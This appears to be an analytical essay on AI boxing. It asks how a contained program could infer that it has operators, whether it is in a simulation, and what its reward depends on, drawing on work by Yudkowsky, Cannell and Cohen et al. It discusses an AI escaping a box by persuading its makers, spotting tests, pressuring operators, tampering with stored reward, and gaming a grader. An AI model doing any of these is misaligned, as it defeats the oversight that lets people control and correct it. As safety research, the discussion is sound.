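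If the operator has a script that lists a reply for every kind of message, and follows it exactly, the calculation by Orseau and colleagues would soon favour treating the operator as a device. This is the right answer for predicting the next reply, even though a person is typing it.

On the causal definition, whether an operator following a script counts as an agent depends on what the operator would do if the script stopped working. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because they usually adapt once they learn that their actions have different consequences, though they add that people can be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts. If the scripted replies began to ruin the experiment, an operator who noticed might abandon the script, and the program would receive replies that a table of past exchanges did not predict. An operator with strict orders to follow the script would give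 the program no such evidence, so it could mistake a person for hardware indefinitely unless whoever wrote the script revised it.

The automatic grader poses the opposite problem. Suppose it marks an answer correct if the right number appears anywhere in the message, and the program starts answering every sum with a list of the numbers from 1 to 100. The designers notice and change the grader to reject lists. When the program puts several numbers in a sentence instead, they change the grader again.

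Each version of the grader is a device, but across versions its rule keeps changing so that only correct answers earn a score. The grader and its designers together are an agent, by the same reasoning that applies to the thermostat and its makers. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar line within reinforcement learning. A trained policy is generally not an agent, because its rule no longer changes, but the training process that produced it is one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

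The program could learn more about this from a longer record. Within a single version it would see only a fixed mapping, but over many versions it would see every loophole close soon after it was used. A table of past replies would fail at each revision, while the hypothesis that something wants to reward only correct answers would predict the direction of the next revision. The program could therefore find evidence of people behind its hardware even if none of them had ever typed it a message.

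### What the observer brings to the question

Where the answer depends on the prior, as with the thermostat, it depends on how the observer chose that prior. A common choice is to give a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. If stating a goal takes ten more bits than stating a rule in the observer's language, the rule starts with an advantage of 1,024 to 1. Another observer, whose language has a short word for that goal, might start with the advantage reversed.

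Orseau and colleagues face a deeper version of the problem. If weights depend on length alone, as in Solomonoff induction, the class of devices includes a general planning program that can imitate any agent, given the agent's goal. The device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of that planner. The researchers consider a prior that also penalises long running times, and so penalises this imitation. But the penalty does not apply to the agent model's planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest offsetting this by penalising goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^−2ℓ. The behaviour of a stone or an operator does not determine how large this penalty should be.

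Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement of agency depends on a frame of reference. To call a system an agent, one has to decide where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. For instance, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. Similarly, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats attributing goals and beliefs to a system as a perspective that an observer can choose to take, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

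Kenton and colleagues point out that their algorithm for applying the causal definition also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a real decision but includes its effects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions. The program is usually in this position, because its record contains the score but not the operator's judgement behind it. Even if it applied the causal test perfectly, it might therefore conclude that the score itself adapts in pursuit of a goal, and never represent a person who chooses it.

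Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The operator in the example might want a good one-page report, a report that will satisfy a supervisor, or to finish by five o'clock, and all three goals could produce the same twelve replies.

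A boxed program doesn't need an answer that holds for every observer, though. If treating a source as an agent helps the program predict the next reply, that advantage is real for that program, given its record and prior. But because the answer depends on the observer's frame, two boxed systems with the same record could reasonably disagree about whether anyone was there.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

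Later researchers have mostly measured how agent-like a system is instead of classifying it as either an agent or a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and reports experiments in more complex environments.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. For each goal, they take the most random policy at each level of competence and keep the one that best predicts the system's choices. The score is the average log probability that this policy gives to those choices, minus the log probability from uniform guessing. A mouse that has two options and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for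 two options.

One can read the score as the average evidence each choice gives for a goal rather than chance. An operator who picks the most useful of four replies 70% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, scores about 0.45 per reply. The program would then need about 16 replies on average to overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000, compared with seven in the flawless run.

MacDermott and colleagues also found that a goal gets harder to detect as it gets easier to satisfy. When they widened the target area in a grid world from one square to four, the best policies scored lower on goal-directedness towards that target, because more policies would have done well anyway. Similarly, an operator who is happy with almost any draft gives the program little evidence of a goal.

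Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, any policy that never randomises is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes is uninformative. For the same reason, the program can't learn what its operator wants from the operator's replies alone. It has to look at something the replies affect, and often the only such thing in its record is its own next message. The measure can also miss a goal that shows only in unfamiliar situations, which MacDermott and colleagues regard as its main drawback compared with the causal approach. But they object that Kenton and colleagues don't define which variables describe the mechanisms behind the others, so whether a situation contains an agent can depend on how one labels it.

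A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's results with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result)

They estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring the height of a block, and then gave it a larger task that combined them, such as building the tallest possible tower. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 did worse on the larger task than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. The same correction for ability matters when judging an operator. Suppose an operator can recognise at most eight of ten errors in a draft and points out seven, while random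 marking would catch two. The operator's score is (7 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 5/6. Comparing them with a perfect reader would lower the score to (7 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 5/8, and make them look less purposeful than they are.

Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids presented as text. They also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself, the walls and the target. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model often seemed to be heading sensibly for where it believed the target was, which was slightly off from the real position.

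This figure probably includes some luck. It was 88.4% in fairly open grids, where several moves may be equally good, and only 37.4% in mazes without loops. Early attempts to alter the model's internal activity at a single layer, in the places where the map was readable, did not change its moves, so the experiment doesn't show that the map guides them. The result is still a reason not to judge goals by behaviour alone. But the program in the box can't look inside its operator, so it has only behaviour to judge by. If the operator misreads a draft and types "shorter" when it is already too short, the program has to work out whether this was a mistake or a sign that the operator wants something else.

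Meanwhile, the operator is making the same kind of judgement about the program. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the difficulty with two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival's choice may depend on how it expects the first mouse to interpret it. Standard measures avoid this regress because they rest on the assumption that nothing else in the environment has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that without this assumption, the calculation soon becomes intractable. If an operator types "shorter" only to see whether the program obeys, the command no longer shows what length of report they want.

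## What a boxed system could infer about the world outside

So far, the program in the box has had to judge its operator from short replies to its own messages. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued more boldly that a capable enough mind could work out from a raw stream of bits what kind of world the bits came from, who sent them and how to influence the senders. In the story, humanity is the mind in the box, probably running as a simulation on an alien computer, and the aliens are its operators.

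### From flickering stars to a psychology

One night, stars across the galaxy start to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Some get brighter and others dimmer, so the changes form a string of binary digits.

Regularities appear within the first 96 seconds. The second group of 32 bits matches the first in all but 7 places, and the third matches the second in all but 9. If the bits were random, two groups would differ in 16 places on average, and would differ in 7 or fewer only about once in 950 comparisons. After 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, the pattern begins to repeat approximately. Each group resembles both the next group and the one 512 places later, much as a pixel in a picture resembles its neighbours in the same row and column. People arrange the groups in rows of 512 and guess that they form a picture in four colours. The stars stop after about seven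 weeks, when the grid has 256 rows and the total is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

The guess is too simple, because neighbours match better along the rows than down the columns, which would not happen in an ordinary flat picture. The "colours" also help to predict which parts of the grid depend on which. After years of work, two theories remain, one treating the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. To check that a theory isn't just fitted to accidents in the data, the scientists show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

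Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits contradict the leading cellular automata, but the grid fits the five-dimensional theory if some of the objects have moved slightly. Physicists now write equations of motion. The third grid adds information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Humanity has now worked out a physics of the outside world, but has not yet identified the senders in it. Some people suspected an intelligence from the first night, because the flickers were timed to reach Earth in step, but more careful thinkers warned that this left a very wide range of possible causes. People can distinguish the senders from their surroundings only millennia later, when some of the objects in the grids extend tentacles, move other objects and form signs with their other tentacles. People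 conclude that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock", and that they can't be very bright because the lessons are so slow and basic. From this people infer how such creatures might have evolved, then how they think, and finally how to persuade them to let humanity out.

At the crucial step, people see certain objects rearrange others while making signs that go with them. A goal such as "teach them a word" predicts the next sign better than a table of past movements does, so the pattern is evidence of an agent in the sense of the previous section. But it isn't evidence that the tentacled objects sent the grids, just as a film of an octopus moving stones isn't evidence that an octopus made the film. To conclude that the objects are the senders, people must also assume that the lesson is meant for them. They can think of this because they have lived among other people and already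 know about teaching, language and persuasion. A mind that had always been alone would have the same grids but lack those hypotheses.

At this step, the boxed program is worse off than the humans in Yudkowsky's story, because its operator never appears in the data. But it can send messages from the start and see what changes, while the humans wait a million years before the senders explain how to signal back.

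### How much a bit can settle

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein did not come close to using sensory data efficiently. His standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data. It uses the prior described in the previous section, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, and the remaining programs vote on the next bit according to their weights:

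P(next bit is 1 | data x) = M(x1) ÷ M(x)

where M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, and x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs remain. One repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints 0101 followed by endless ones and is 13 bits long. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0.

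This prior limits how many wrong guesses the method can make. If the true program is K bits long, it always keeps its weight of 2^−K, so M(x) never falls below that. Each wrong guess at least halves M(x), so the method can guess wrong at most K times, however long the stream runs. If a program for the aliens' world and its link to the stars were 20,000 bits long, the method would make at most 20,000 wrong guesses in the 4,194,304 bits of the first grid.

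People sometimes objected to Yudkowsky that a finite amount of data can support only limited conclusions. He agrees, but thinks they imagine the limit to be far lower than it is. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability of p predict a 1 and all the others predict a 0. With probability p, a 1 arrives and eliminates 1 − p. With probability 1 − p, a 0 arrives and eliminates p. The expected loss is

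p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a bit has probability p of being 1, the expected share of probability that observing it eliminates is largest when p = 0.5, where it equals one half. When p = 0.9, it is only 0.18. A 0 would then eliminate 90% of the probability, but it would arrive only one time in ten.

Twenty bits that each halve the remaining hypotheses can single out one of 2^20 (about a million) equally likely hypotheses. By the same reasoning, 4,194,304 such bits could single out one hypothesis from a number that takes over 1.2 million digits to write. The aliens' grid provides far less information because it is highly redundant, and a redundant message can't carry more information than its compressed version.

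The boxed system's operator chooses each reply from four stock replies, so one reply carries at most two bits and twelve carry at most 24. The flawless run of twelve in the previous section favoured a goal over a lookup table by 232,000 to 1, which is almost 18 bits of evidence.

The bits a program receives must also be correlated with the fact it is trying to infer. If the operator would type the same replies with the same probabilities whatever their eye colour, a million replies would not change the program's beliefs about their eyes. But Yudkowsky's condition for learning nothing is that the correlation is exactly zero across all the worlds the observer considers probable. Replies in Finnish, for example, would give a little information about eye colour to a program whose prior links the language to eye colour.

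### The falling apple

In the story's most disputed sentence, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis". He adds that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal takes this to mean that the AI would give general relativity a fairly high probability, and argues that the AI could not do this. titotal accepts that the AI could make some early inferences. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the image than points near its edge, and markings disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite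 side, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

Gravity is harder to find. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. A video of them falling shows both accelerating downwards at the same rate and neither moving towards the other, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to isolate it with a massive ball, a torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind. From the video alone, the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders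 of magnitude more massive than anything in view. General relativity has even less support, since the observations that favoured it over Newton's theory required telescopes.

titotal finally admits that the two pictures in the article, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer-generated. The software behind them included neither theory of gravity, so nobody could correctly deduce either theory from the way those objects behaved.

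Other readers replied that the movement of the apple is only a small part of the evidence. Real apples depend on chemistry, and few simple sets of physical laws may allow chemistry at all. Even the artificial apple was presumably modelled by someone who had seen a real one. Simplicity was also disputed. titotal argues that anyone simulating an apple would program only the laws that gave the right picture with the least computation, but Solomonoff's prior counts only the length of a program, and a short program can take a lot of computation to run.

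The two sides are partly discussing different claims. A system that had explored enough mathematics could have the equations of general relativity among its hypotheses before it saw the first frame, and Yudkowsky's sentence requires little more than that. titotal asks whether the system could use what it learned to achieve anything, which is the more relevant question for a box. If two hypotheses predict the same frames, more intelligence will not help the system tell from those frames which is true. It can help the system notice where their predictions differ, or think of an experiment, but the system still needs the observation.

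### Cost, priors and file formats

Solomonoff induction also assumes unlimited computing power. No algorithm can calculate its weights exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce another bit. Limiting the search to short programs doesn't help much. A program that draws a simple three-dimensional scene can fit into 64 bytes, but there are about 10^154 programs of that length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

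The usual reply is that a clever searcher would try mathematically natural ideas first, such as projecting a three-dimensional space onto a flat grid, rather than go through programs in order. Yudkowsky's scientists work this way, and their civilisation spends ten years on each frame.

But a searcher that tries projections early in effect gives them a high prior, which helps only if the data are a projection. The prior raises another problem when the data come from a camera. A complete hypothesis must include both the laws of the world and a rule that picks out part of it and turns that part into pixels. Solomonoff's prior penalises the length of both, so it might give more weight to false laws that lead easily to the pixels than to true laws together with a planet, an apple and a camera. Likewise, a boxed program that knew all of physics would still need many more bits to specify that a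 particular person is sitting at a particular keyboard.

In 2022 readers of the story argued about an earlier step, working out how the data is laid out, which Yudkowsky's aliens make easy by sending a plain grid. Someone who has only an image file doesn't know how many bits describe each pixel, how many colour channels share those bits, or where the header ends. Compressed video isn't laid out as a grid. A file of sensor readings might contain a number that rises and falls smoothly, with nothing to show whether it is a temperature or a voltage. The optimists suggested trying every possible image width and keeping the one at which neighbouring pixels match best, but the sceptics answered that this width might be wrong.

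A contest a few weeks later gave the optimists some support. The organiser published a binary file of 2,095 numbers without explanation, and within two days other readers found the short program that had generated it. The organiser thought the puzzle had been too easy because the numbers were in a standard format and the file recorded everything the program did. By contrast, a camera or an operator's reply gives only a small sample of a much larger world.

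### Recovering the shape of an unknown message

*An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a receiver can recover the dimensions of a message from a stream of bits, without knowing how the sender encoded it and without being able to reply. One example is the message that astronomers sent into space from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. The message's 1,679 bits form a picture when arranged in 23 columns and 73 rows. At the wrong width, the picture breaks up and looks close to random.

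The method arranges the stream at many different widths and estimates how complex each resulting picture is. It cuts the picture into small patches and looks up each patch in a catalogue of what very short computer programs produce. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, puts the number of programs in the trillions. A patch that many of them produce counts as simple:

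complexity of a patch ≈ −log₂(share of programs that produce it)

A patch has a complexity of 10 bits if one program in 1,024 produces it, and about 20 bits if one in a million does. This measure is a small, computable stand-in for Solomonoff's weights, which also favour whatever short programs tend to produce. The widths at which total complexity drops sharply are the candidates for the original shape.

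For the Arecibo message, complexity dropped at the correct width. In a set of six very different images, the correct width ranked in the top three for every image and first for four. Zenil and colleagues then tested the method on 102 photographs of varied objects. It produced 29,511 candidate shapes, or about 289 per photograph, and in 80% of cases the correct shape had the lowest complexity.

Noise weakened the result considerably. With 3% of the Arecibo bits replaced at random, a small drop remained at the correct width, but it disappeared with more noise. The method tolerated much more noise when the researchers first enlarged the picture sixfold in each direction, but only someone who already knows the shape of a message can add redundancy this way.

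*Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, a companion paper by Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), applied the method to a three-dimensional scan of a knee. The top candidate was a mirror image of the knee, and the correct image came second. The paper also explains that the method depends on redundancy because a perfectly compressed message looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the compression scheme, and no rearrangement makes it simpler.

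These experiments support only the early part of Yudkowsky's chain, in which people find a grid in a stream. Hutson points out that after recovering a picture, one would still have to decide whether a shape in it was an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge. Order is poor evidence of an intelligent sender. Zenil and colleagues note that a purely mechanical process, such as a suitable orbit, could encode even the digits of π. The method also assumes that the sender is not trying to mislead the receiver.

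People can decode more when the sender wants them to understand. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, an online discussion of a mock alien message, one participant with a lot of practice in binary numbers reports decoding it in a few hours. The operator's replies in the box fall somewhere between the two cases, because they are meant to be understood, but by someone who already knows the language.

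### Raising a system in a made-up world

If a system can learn only about things that affect its data, designers could try to give it data with as little connection to the outside as possible. *Boxing an AI?* (tailcalled, 2015) suggests connecting an AI to a complex computer game and never telling it about the box, because "you can't escape from a prison if you don't know it exists".

One commenter compared the designers to a three-year-old trying to hide something from an adult. In reply, tailcalled gave a form of the information bound. We know how an ideal reasoner updates its beliefs, and we can roughly estimate how complex the truth about the box is and how much information we have given the AI. If the truth takes far more bits to specify than the AI has received, it can't be confident of the details, however clever it is. tailcalled conceded that the AI would probably consider that it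 might be in a box, but argued that it would have no evidence of this and would know too little about humans to manipulate them.

Jacob Cannell (2022) gives a much more detailed version in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He proposes testing designs for AI systems in simulated worlds that he calls simboxes. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would be whole fantasy societies. The systems would grow up there, cooperate and compete, and perhaps face a final choice between giving up their lives to resurrect everyone else and keeping permanent power. Human judges would score their behaviour and inspect their thoughts, but the scores would never reach the systems. A system that didn't know about the test would have no reason to behave well just to pass it.

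Cannell argues that such systems would be much less able than humans to discover that they live in a simulation. They would know only a world without advanced technology, and would lack even the words "computation" and "simulation". Their senses would be adapted to the simulated physics, so a system that grew up in a cartoon world would have no reason to find our world more real. Intelligence would not make up for this, because what a mind can do depends on the knowledge around it. Cannell suggests that if Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he would probably have become a farmer, or at best another Plato.

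A system that shares a simulated world with other agents may become very good at distinguishing agents from devices. But its operators don't appear in that world, so it could have a detailed concept of a person and never apply it to the people watching.

A boxed system might still guess that somebody is watching. Cannell worries more about systems inventing religions than about them discovering computers. A system that believes in a god who rewards kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, which would spoil a test of its altruism. Cannell notes that human societies have repeatedly arrived at such beliefs, and recommends designing worlds whose religions don't judge altruism. A system could believe in a judge without any evidence about its actual operators, and that belief could change its behaviour just as such evidence could.

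The isolation in Cannell's design is also incomplete. Human writers would design the worlds, and models trained on human text would fill in everything from landscapes to minor characters. Human players might enter as "divine intervention" to guide the early training. Each of these would give the system information about people. These influences may be hard to remove, since a world without them would be a poor test of how a system treats humans. One commenter on tailcalled's proposal suggested using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very simple rules, because it contains almost no information about our world. Another objected that an AI that knew only that world would be useless in ours, and that its behaviour there would predict little about its behaviour here.

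Cannell thinks it could be difficult to contain a moderately superhuman AI that had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. He also thinks its knowledge would spoil the test. For both reasons, he advises against putting such a system in a simbox. His case for simboxes applies only to systems that developers raise from the start without human knowledge, which excludes any language model trained on ordinary text.

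### Recognising the real world

Another proposal would let the AI know about simulations. Developers would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it could never be sure it had reached the real world. It would then behave well everywhere, in case its operators were still testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

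The proposal is a bet on the AI's probabilities. Suppose that the AI would gain G by betraying its operators in the real world and lose L by doing so in a simulation. If q is its probability of being in a simulation, it holds back only when

q × L > (1 − q) × G

If q is 0.9, the AI will hold back if L is more than a ninth of G. Suppose the AI then notices something 1,000 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds in favour of reality rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and q falls below 0.01. The AI will now hold back only if L is more than 111 times G. The proposal therefore fails if the real world differs from the simulations in ways the AI can notice and the developers can't imitate.

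Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the real world differs from a simulated environment in several ways. It is much larger and more detailed, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, while a simulated environment is usually smaller than the AI inside it. The real world also responds to the AI on a scale that is hard to fake. If a superhumanly intelligent AI made a trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds might follow within a day. Most importantly, the AI's existence makes sense in the real world, which has simple physical laws, animals that evolved under them, and a history in which those animals built computers. The laws of the computer game Minecraft could not plausibly have produced an AI.

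A simulation also contains evidence about its makers. If a game world has written signs but no history that could have produced the alphabet, or houses built for bodies that nobody in the game has, its inhabitants have reason to look for a maker outside it. Such details can also suggest what the makers were like, as the choice of arithmetic problems does in the running example. The makers could remove some of these clues by choosing a simpler world, but they can't easily remove the AI itself, whose design is too complicated to have arisen by chance in such a world.

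This argument works better against nested simulations than against Cannell's simboxes. An AI that moves from one world to another can compare them, and it needs only to recognise that the latest is the first that makes sense on its own. A simbox system never leaves its first world during the test. It could notice that nothing in that world explains its own origin, but people were in the same position before anyone had thought of evolution. Most of them concluded that gods had made them, and they learned almost nothing true about how the world worked from that belief. A system that notices the missing explanation may likewise suspect that it has makers long before it can learn anything reliable about them.

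Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence in the real world might wonder whether that world is a simulation too. They reply that it would have no particular reason to think the simulators cared how it treated humans. This closes a gap in their argument, because even an AI that couldn't rule out a simulation would not know which behaviour the simulators would reward.

### Which steps need a superintelligence

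Experiments by Zenil and colleagues show that finding the shape of a regular stream takes only a lookup table and enough time. Suspecting that one's world is artificial doesn't take superhuman ability either. Commenters on tailcalled's post pointed out that human philosophers already take the idea seriously. Philosophers did so only after computers and games had made it easy to imagine, which fits Cannell's view that the suspicion depends more on culture than on intelligence.

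Only a superintelligence could do what the claim about three frames of an apple describes, and even it might fail. But a boxed system rarely needs to learn so much from so little data. A program that gains a tenth of a bit about some fact from each reply collects 20 bits in 200 replies. If the operator talks to it for months, ordinary statistical learning can make up for lower intelligence. Limiting the amount of data would therefore be a real safeguard, but it would remove much of what makes the system useful.

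Distinguishing the senders from their surroundings seems to depend more on having the right hypothesis than on exceptional intelligence. A child who saw the tentacled creatures make the same sign each time they held up a rock would probably understand that this was a lesson. A mind without any concept of teaching would have to invent it, which might require great intelligence.

The last step, from knowing that senders exist to knowing how to persuade them, has the least support. In Yudkowsky's story, humanity learns to persuade the aliens after watching them for millennia, with a theory of evolution to guide its guesses. The theory of induction doesn't imply that a few thousand typed replies would be enough for a system that started with no knowledge of people. A model trained on human writing starts with a great deal of that knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that current systems can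 often detect when people are testing them.

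## Does reward come from the operator or from the machine that stores it?

A program may infer that it has an operator without determining what its reward depends on. When the operator in the running example types a score of 0.8, the computer stores the number in a memory cell, and the program reads it from there. The program could therefore model its reward as either the number the operator gives or the number the cell holds.

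The "given" model says that the reward is the number the operator types, and the "stored" model says that it is the number in the memory cell. Both models give every score the same probability as long as the cell keeps what the operator typed, so the odds between them change only when the two numbers differ. If the operator types 0.2 and a fault leaves a 1 in the cell, the program reads a 1, as the "stored" model predicted, and the odds shift toward that model.

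The choice matters because a program that maximises reward will act on whichever model it believes. There are also more than two candidates, since the operator has reasons for typing a number:

| What the program takes its reward to be | What would raise it |
|---|---|
| How satisfied the operator is | Good work, or work that only looks good |
| The number the operator types | Either of these, or pressure on the operator |
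| The number in the memory cell | Any of these, or anything else that changes the cell |

A program isn't safe for a person just because it knows its reward comes from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that having a human in the reward loop gives a system an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

Researchers call interfering with the reward signal itself "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a badly chosen rule. The program that answered every sum with a list of numbers exploited the grader's rule. The designers could respond by writing a better rule, but that wouldn't help if the program could change the cell that holds the result.

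### A sealed room with the operator inside

Boxed Myopic AI, the theoretical system described earlier, is meant to make this ambiguity harmless. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the fullest account. The AI's messages reach only the operator, who is sealed in the room with it, whereas in the usual picture of a box they pass straight into the world.

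The system works in episodes of m steps. At step j it chooses messages to maximise only the reward that it expects in the rest of the current episode:

V = E[r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{m−1}]

The operator can press a button to leave. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and fills any remaining steps with empty replies and rewards of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it.

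Cohen and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. During an episode, the system's messages affect the room, including the operator, and the room affects the replies and rewards. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, so a message's effects on the outside world come too late to change the rewards of the episode in which the system sent it. The system is trying to get only those rewards, so a plan to gain power outside would not help it.

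This reasoning holds even if the system knows about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it directly. It might notice, for instance, that operators return with questions that nothing in the room could have prompted. The design is meant to make the system indifferent to the outside world, even if it understands that world well.

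When the door opens, however, the episode's rewards are final only in the sense that the computer has stored them, and stored numbers can change. The system might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory cell. This would achieve nothing if reward is what the operator gave, but it might increase the reward if reward is what the cell holds. Both models fit the record equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, so the causal diagram alone can't guarantee that the system will be indifferent to what happens outside.

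### A prior that freezes the outside world

Since the data can't decide between the models, Cohen and colleagues use the prior. Each world model in their system is a simple computer with two working memories. One has a fixed length of ℓ cells and is available during an episode. The other is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes, when it can't output any replies or rewards. In the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues, the prior weight of a model is proportional to

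β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1

The 2021 version also counts the simple computer's internal states, because doubling them is equivalent to adding one memory cell.

Under "given", a model needs to track only the room during an episode. It can compute events outside it afterwards, using the unlimited memory. Under "stored", the reward may depend on what the operator does after leaving the room. The model has to work that out before it can output the episode's rewards, so it needs more of the limited memory.

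Suppose this takes 20 extra cells. "Given" then starts with an advantage of about a million to 1 if β is 0.5, or 10^20 to 1 if β is 0.1. Ordinary replies never reduce this advantage, because both models predict them equally well. The system also plans each episode using only its most probable model, so once "given" is ahead, "stored" has no influence on what the system does.

### What the theorems guarantee

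To learn how to do its tasks, the system sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses the messages. It does this with probability

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant that the designers choose. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value, because the system starts with a finite amount of uncertainty to resolve. The mentor's help becomes rarer but need not stop. If p were 1/i in episode i, for example, the sum of squares would never exceed 1.65, and the mentor would take about 14 of the first million episodes.

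The system's predictions approach the truth, both for the messages it sends and for those the mentor would send. So in the limit, it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than any human, but they offer this as speculation.

The result about indifference is weaker. A world model is called benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's messages. The theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that the system eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

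The proof works by ruling out models that aren't benign. The system's most probable model eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate about what follows the messages the system actually sends. If β is small enough, this model will probably also end up using no more memory within an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. Cohen and colleagues assume that every model which is almost perfectly accurate but not benign uses more memory than that, so the most probable model will probably end up benign.

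They call this last step the Space Requirements Assumption. The intuition is that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. But the assumption also covers models whose rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the real world, which aren't benign either. A compact model could be accurate about the few kinds of message that the system sends and wrong about all the others, like the model of a fixed routine described earlier. The theorem requires every such model that isn't benign to be larger than the true model, which is much less obvious.

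The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. A smaller β makes the safety result more probable, but it also lowers the prior weight of the true model if that model needs a lot of memory. The proven limit on the mentor's involvement is inversely proportional to that weight. Making the system more reliably indifferent could therefore mean relying on the mentor for much longer.

### A test on ten small environments

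Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model. They used the September 2019 public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for reinforcement learning. For each environment, they chose the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. They left out environments that agents observe as raw pixels.

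This left ten environments. The networks were 8 to 24 units wide in environments with two to four numbers describing the state, and 64 to 128 units wide in those with six to eleven. The two largest environments, with 24 numbers each, had networks of 400 and 1,600 units.

The trend only loosely supports the assumption. The two largest environments are an ordinary and a harder version of the same walking task, so the fourfold difference between them can't come from the size of the state. An environment with three state numbers needed only 8 units, while one with two needed 20. People entering a leaderboard also have little reason to make their networks as small as possible.

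More importantly, the test compares unrelated environments, while the assumption is about a room and the larger world that contains it. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare an environment with one that strictly contains it, but they found no such data. They present the test mainly as a demonstration that researchers can study the assumption empirically.

### Objections to the sealed room

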